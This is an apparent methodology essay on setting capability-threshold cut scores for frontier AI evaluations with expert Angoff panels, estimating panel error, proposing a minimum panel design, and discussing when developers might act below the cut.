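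For a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a confidence level for every combination of risk factor and task. The researchers carried this uncertainty through to their estimates of total harm, but still advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is mildly encouraging for the Angoff method, in which judges estimate only probabilities, although a scale that stops at 100% also leaves less room to disagree.

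### Five judges and ten tasks

An Angoff panel would reverse the pilot's question. The judges would imagine a model that has only just reached the capability of concern and estimate the chance that it completes each task. Suppose five judges rate ten tasks and the resulting cut score is 65%.

No variance components exist for such a panel, so those of the Emirates medical faculty will have to stand in. If the cut applies only to these ten tasks, the error variance is:

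52.64 / 5 + 209.50 / (5 × 10) = 10.53 + 4.19 = 14.72

The standard error is therefore 3.8 percentage points. If the tasks are a sample from a larger domain, the item variance adds 58.94 / 10, or 5.89, to the error variance, and the standard error rises to 4.5 points.

With five judges, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78. If the tasks are fixed, the interval runs from 54% to 76%, a margin of about 11 points either way. If the model attempts each task once, it can only score in multiples of 10%, and both 60% and 70% fall inside the interval.

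Disagreements about individual tasks make up 28% of the error variance here, compared with 3% for the medical school, where ten judges rated 120 questions. Feedback that helps judges rate particular tasks more consistently would therefore help an AI threshold panel more than it would help the medical school.

AI experts may well differ more than teachers at one school who all know the same students, and the table shows the effect if they do. The last row uses variance components calculated from the five complete sets of final estimates in the cyber pilot, where judge variance was about 81 and the remainder about 52.

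| Variance components | Standard error, tasks fixed | 95% margin, tasks fixed | Standard error, tasks sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates faculty | 3.8 | ±11 | 4.5 |
| Judge variance doubled | 5.0 | ±14 | 5.6 |
| Judge variance four times as large | 6.8 | ±19 | 7.2 |
| Cyber pilot | 4.2 | ±12 | 5.6 |

The pilot's row is close to the faculty's, but it deserves little weight because the experts were answering a different question and had discussed their answers. Nearly all the variation in the experts' averages was between the two groups, so the five experts gave closer to two independent opinions than five.

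The figures in the last column could be much too low, because the faculty's questions were of fairly similar difficulty and evaluation tasks can range from trivial to nearly impossible. If the tasks' average ratings had a variance of 500, the standard error with sampled tasks would be 8 points. An organiser can avoid much of this error by choosing tasks to cover set levels of difficulty instead of drawing them at random.

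An 11-point margin is larger than the differences between three models' scores on the virology test, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. If a panel set a cut score of 0.58 with this margin, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.69 and include all three models. To reduce the margin to three points, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the panel would need 34 judges rating ten tasks. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, it would need about 25 judges.

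A panel of five therefore can't tell which of two successive models crossed the threshold. The panel could still be useful when a model's score is far from the cut score. For example, a score of 20% would be clearly below the interval and 95% clearly above it.

The model's score also has error. If a model had a 65% chance of success on every task and attempted each once, its score would have a standard error of 15 points. Repeating each task ten times would reduce that to about 5 points, and 100 times to 1.5. Developers can repeat a test this many times, unlike exam boards, so the cut score will often be harder to estimate precisely than the model's score.

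### When the panel is a large part of the pool

Some thresholds concern skills that few people have. Anthropic defines its novel-weapons threshold by whether a model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". A panel of five judges might include half of the people qualified to serve on it.

If there are only N qualified people and n of them serve, the usual formula overstates the error. An analyst should multiply the variance from the choice of judges by this factor:

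1 − n / N

With five judges from a pool of ten, the factor is 0.5. If the whole pool serves, the factor is zero because no other panel could be drawn from it.

The factor applies only to lasting differences between judges. Part of a judge's stringency varies from day to day, and that part would still add error even if the panel included every expert in the world. In the study of psychiatry registrars by Verheggen and colleagues, about a quarter of the variance in stringency changed between dates. The table applies the factor to the five-judge example in two ways. The middle column assumes that all of the judges' disagreement is lasting. The last column assumes that a quarter of the variance in stringency is temporary and that all disagreements about individual tasks are slips.

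| Qualified people | Standard error if all disagreement lasts | Standard error if some is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.6 |

An organiser can use the factor only if they list the qualified people before recruiting and draw the panel at random from that list. People who accept an invitation are not a random draw. The experts who agreed to estimate cyber risks may have been more worried about AI than those who declined, or less busy. Even if the 43 people approached for the larger study had been the entire field, the factor would have reduced the standard error for the nine who took part by only 11%.

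The smaller error applies only to the people on the list, so a government that wants to know whether next year's experts or another country's would agree should leave the factor out.

In a small field the judges may also know each other. The nine named participants in the cyber pilot came from six organisations, three of which sent two people each. Three of the nine later co-authored the larger study. Experts who share an employer or read the same few papers may make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their cuts were 0.2, the standard error in the five-judge example would be 5.8 points instead of 3.8. The pilot's organisers sensibly put colleagues in different groups. A developer's own staff also share a reason to favour a higher cut, since a lower one could delay their employer's product.

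### Checking judges when the examinees are AI models

Van der Linden's index C needs task difficulties estimated from many examinees' answers, but the original Cybench study tested only eight models. With eight examinees, the success rate on a task of medium difficulty has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which is as large as many of the mistakes the index is supposed to find.

Adding more models may help less than adding more students. Several versions of one model share most of their training, so they are not separate examinees the way classmates are. Models also tend to succeed on nearly all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. When the US and British government institutes tested five models on Cybench, every model solved with complete reliability at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken human teams up to 32 minutes. The models solved only a few of the tasks that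 had taken longer. Such results separate easy tasks from hard ones but help little in ranking the tasks within each group by difficulty.

Most AI evaluations don't estimate task difficulty. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, notes that nearly all report average accuracy, which treats every question as equally informative. Some developers do put models on a common scale. Anthropic, for example, uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0). But an organiser can't use a scale of general capability to determine how hard ten particular virology tasks are.

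Human solving times are a possible substitute. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses a set rate, such as 10%. An organiser could compare each judge's ratings with curves like these. A judge whose ratings fell much more gradually with difficulty than any real model's success rate would be using too little of the scale.

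However, solving times are a rough guide to difficulty. Experts in the pilot noted that some puzzles take a long time only because they are tedious. Expert 1 lowered the estimate from 45% to 40% between the second puzzle and the third, although the third had taken human teams three times as long. The expert had explained that the third puzzle needed less creativity, so the lower estimate reflected a disagreement with the difficulty ranking. An automatic rule would still have flagged it as a contradiction, since a model whose hardest solvable task is harder should be at least as helpful.

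Other odd estimates are harder to defend. In the larger study, one expert gave the same number for every task linked to a risk factor. Another gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which would mean access to AI made the attackers worse. The researchers could spot both without any data from models.

An organiser can build more checks like these into the test. If one task contains every step of another plus some extra work, no model should have a better chance on the longer task. A judge who gives the longer task a higher chance of success has made a mistake, whatever the true difficulty of either. Two or three such pairs among ten tasks would identify ratings to ask about, though they would not measure consistency precisely.

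### How a cut goes out of date

An exam cut score can last for years if the board equates new forms with the old one. A cut score for AI models is likely to go out of date sooner, even if the tasks stay the same.

One reason is that developers change the definition of the borderline model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new weapons threshold is strictly harder to cross. If he is right, a panel that rated tasks under the old definition would have imagined a weaker model, and its cut score would be too low for the new definition.

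Changes in the software around a test can also shift scores. Anthropic updated its virology test so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they are small next to an 11-point margin, but the update that produced them was supposed to leave the test equivalent.

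A model may also have seen the tasks in training, and then a score of 65% no longer indicates the ability the judges had in mind. Anthropic uses unpublished data to prevent this in its tests on designing biological sequences. An Angoff panel should do the same, but then the public can't see the tasks and has to rely on the published ratings.

Judges' expectations can drift too. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that more than 12 experts gave Claude Mythos Preview a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. The biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 in September was also 2. Mythos 5.1 may have been no more helpful than Mythos Preview, or the experts may have come to expect more. Some biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated 5.1 equal or lower. Using the same judges makes it possible to compare models without assuming that two different panels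 used the scale in the same way.

Finally, a test can become too easy. Anthropic's recent models beat the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, and the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, says that evaluations for the most serious thresholds have moved from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" as models keep passing the tests. An Angoff cut would at least make those impressions explicit, but only on tasks that the borderline model would sometimes fail.

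Models can improve quickly relative to the error in a cut. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, and by October a newer Claude model solved about 60%. At that rate, a margin of 11 points equals about two months of progress. The larger cyber study needed weeks or months of the experts' time for one risk model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, two months after the card for the previous versions, so a panel convened for each new model would always be late. Setting the cut before the model exists makes more sense, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing an evaluation.

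### A minimum design

A defensible panel doesn't have to be large or expensive, but it needs more than five people in one meeting. The following design would be close to the minimum:

1. Describe the borderline model in writing. The description should cover who is using the model, what tools it has, how many attempts it gets at each task and whether it must succeed every time. Experts in the cyber pilot raised several of these questions during the workshop and answered under slightly different assumptions.
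2. List the qualified people and their employers, draw at least ten at random, and replace those who decline from the same list. Publish how many declined.
3. Divide them into two panels of five with separate facilitators, and put colleagues on different panels.
4. Have every judge rate all ten tasks alone before anyone discusses any of them.
5. Let each panel discuss its ratings and rate again, and keep both sets.
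6. Ask the judges to rate the same tasks once more about a month later, without seeing their earlier ratings.
7. Fix the reasons for excluding a judge in advance, and report the cut with and without anyone excluded.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a sound sequence for AI risk estimates in which experts answer individually, discuss, then revise. The cyber pilot repeated this sequence for each puzzle, so the experts had already discussed the first puzzle when they gave their "individual" estimates for the second. One expert in Group B gave "From discussion" as the reason for a first estimate on the last puzzle. Only the individual estimates for the first puzzle were independent, and almost everyone stayed near the 25% baseline on that puzzle.

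*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* also calls for experts to reach consensus on whether a result exceeds the threshold. A developer does need one decision, but if the panel records only its consensus, it loses the evidence of how much another panel might differ.

With the faculty's variance components, a cut score set by ten judges would have a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% margin of error of about 6, compared with 11 for five judges. Doubling the panel nearly halves the margin because the t multiplier falls along with the standard error. Doubling the number of tasks instead would reduce the standard error for five judges only from 3.8 to 3.6 points.

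The second panel would reliably reveal only large disagreements. Chance differences between judges would give the gap between two panels of five a standard error of 5.4 points, so the gap would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. A second panel could still have exposed a split like the one in the cyber pilot, where the two groups' averages over the five puzzles were 17 points apart.

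The workload is manageable, since ten judges rating ten tasks would make 100 ratings a round, compared with 1,200 for the Emirates exam. The pilot allowed 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion, which its organisers thought was too short. At half an hour per task, rating and discussion would take each judge about five hours, plus training and the repeat.

The published report should include all the variance components and the full table of ratings by judge and task, with names removed, so that anyone can recalculate the error for a different purpose. The cyber pilot comes close, but its table is blank for two experts on the last three puzzles. These are apparently the experts the researchers excluded, and without their ratings readers can't see how much the exclusions changed the averages. Excluding people who misread the question was reasonable, but one of the two had already revised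 an estimate from 75% to 30% after the first discussion, so a clearer question might have saved both sets of answers.

The report should also give each panel's cut, the date, the version of the test and an expiry condition. New ratings would be due when the developer redefines the threshold, the model gets substantially better tools, or the tasks leak.

### Acting below the cut

Missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to act before a model's score reaches the cut. If a model can help someone build a weapon and the developer doesn't notice, many people could die. A developer that restricts a harmless model loses customers, and researchers lose a useful tool.

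How far before depends on the two costs. If M is the cost of a missed capability and F the cost of a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds:

F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad, this is 1/20, or 5%. The table gives the scores at which a developer would act if the panel's cut were 65%. It counts a model as over the threshold if its score exceeds the average cut that all such panels would set.

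| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Chance that justifies acting | Act at, five judges | Act at, ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 9 times | 10% | 59% | 61% |
| 19 times | 5% | 57% | 60% |
| 99 times | 1% | 51% | 57% |

A developer who acts at 54%, the lower end of the five-judge panel's 95% interval, is treating a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be far too low for a biological weapon and too high for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails. A developer who uses the lower end because 95% is customary has set the ratio without considering whether it fits the risk.

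Critics could object that acting at the lower end of the interval makes policy depend on the panel's error. A badly run panel has a wider interval, so a developer would have to restrict its model at a lower score even though the model and the danger are the same. Two equally dangerous models could face different rules because one panel happened to agree more. The action point would also be less stable than the cut. If organisers kept convening panels of five, the cuts would typically differ from their average by 3.8 points, but the lower ends of the intervals would differ from theirs by 5.3, because five judges also give a poor estimate of their own error.

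An organiser who wanted strict rules could also exploit this by keeping the panel small, and one who wanted lenient rules could encourage the judges to discuss their ratings until they agreed.

The objection is a good reason not to recalculate the margin from each small panel, but a weaker reason not to have a margin at all. Acting exactly at 65% would also let noise set policy, since another panel might have said 60% or 70%, and it would treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A better rule would fix the margin in advance, based on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other and on an error estimated from many panels. The margin would then not vary from panel to panel, and chance agreement among five people would not shrink it. Until enough panels exist to estimate that error, an organiser could set a minimum margin based on a cautious assumption, such as twice the faculty's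 judge variance.

Developers already leave margins for another reason, to give themselves time to prepare protections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes safety buffers, which trigger action some distance before the threshold. A buffer meant to cover three months of progress does not also cover an error in the cut. If the correct cut is 11 points lower than the panel thought, and a model improves as fast as Claude did on Cybench in 2025, two of those three months would be lost before anyone noticed.

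Action need not be all or nothing either. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed its novel-weapons threshold, but it still restricted access to their advanced biology capabilities. This resembles acting inside the interval, although Anthropic did not calculate one. The caution had a downside. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that Fable 5 can help researchers develop treatments and that beneficial and harmful requests are often hard to tell apart.

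A panel's interval could support a graded rule of this kind. With a cut of 65% and ten judges, a score below 59% would require only routine monitoring. Between 59% and 65%, the developer would restrict the riskiest uses and commission further tests. At 65% or above, the full protections would apply. The lower boundary would still depend partly on the panel's error, but a mistake there would lead to some extra testing and a few blocked requests, which is much less harmful than a mistake about whether to release the model.
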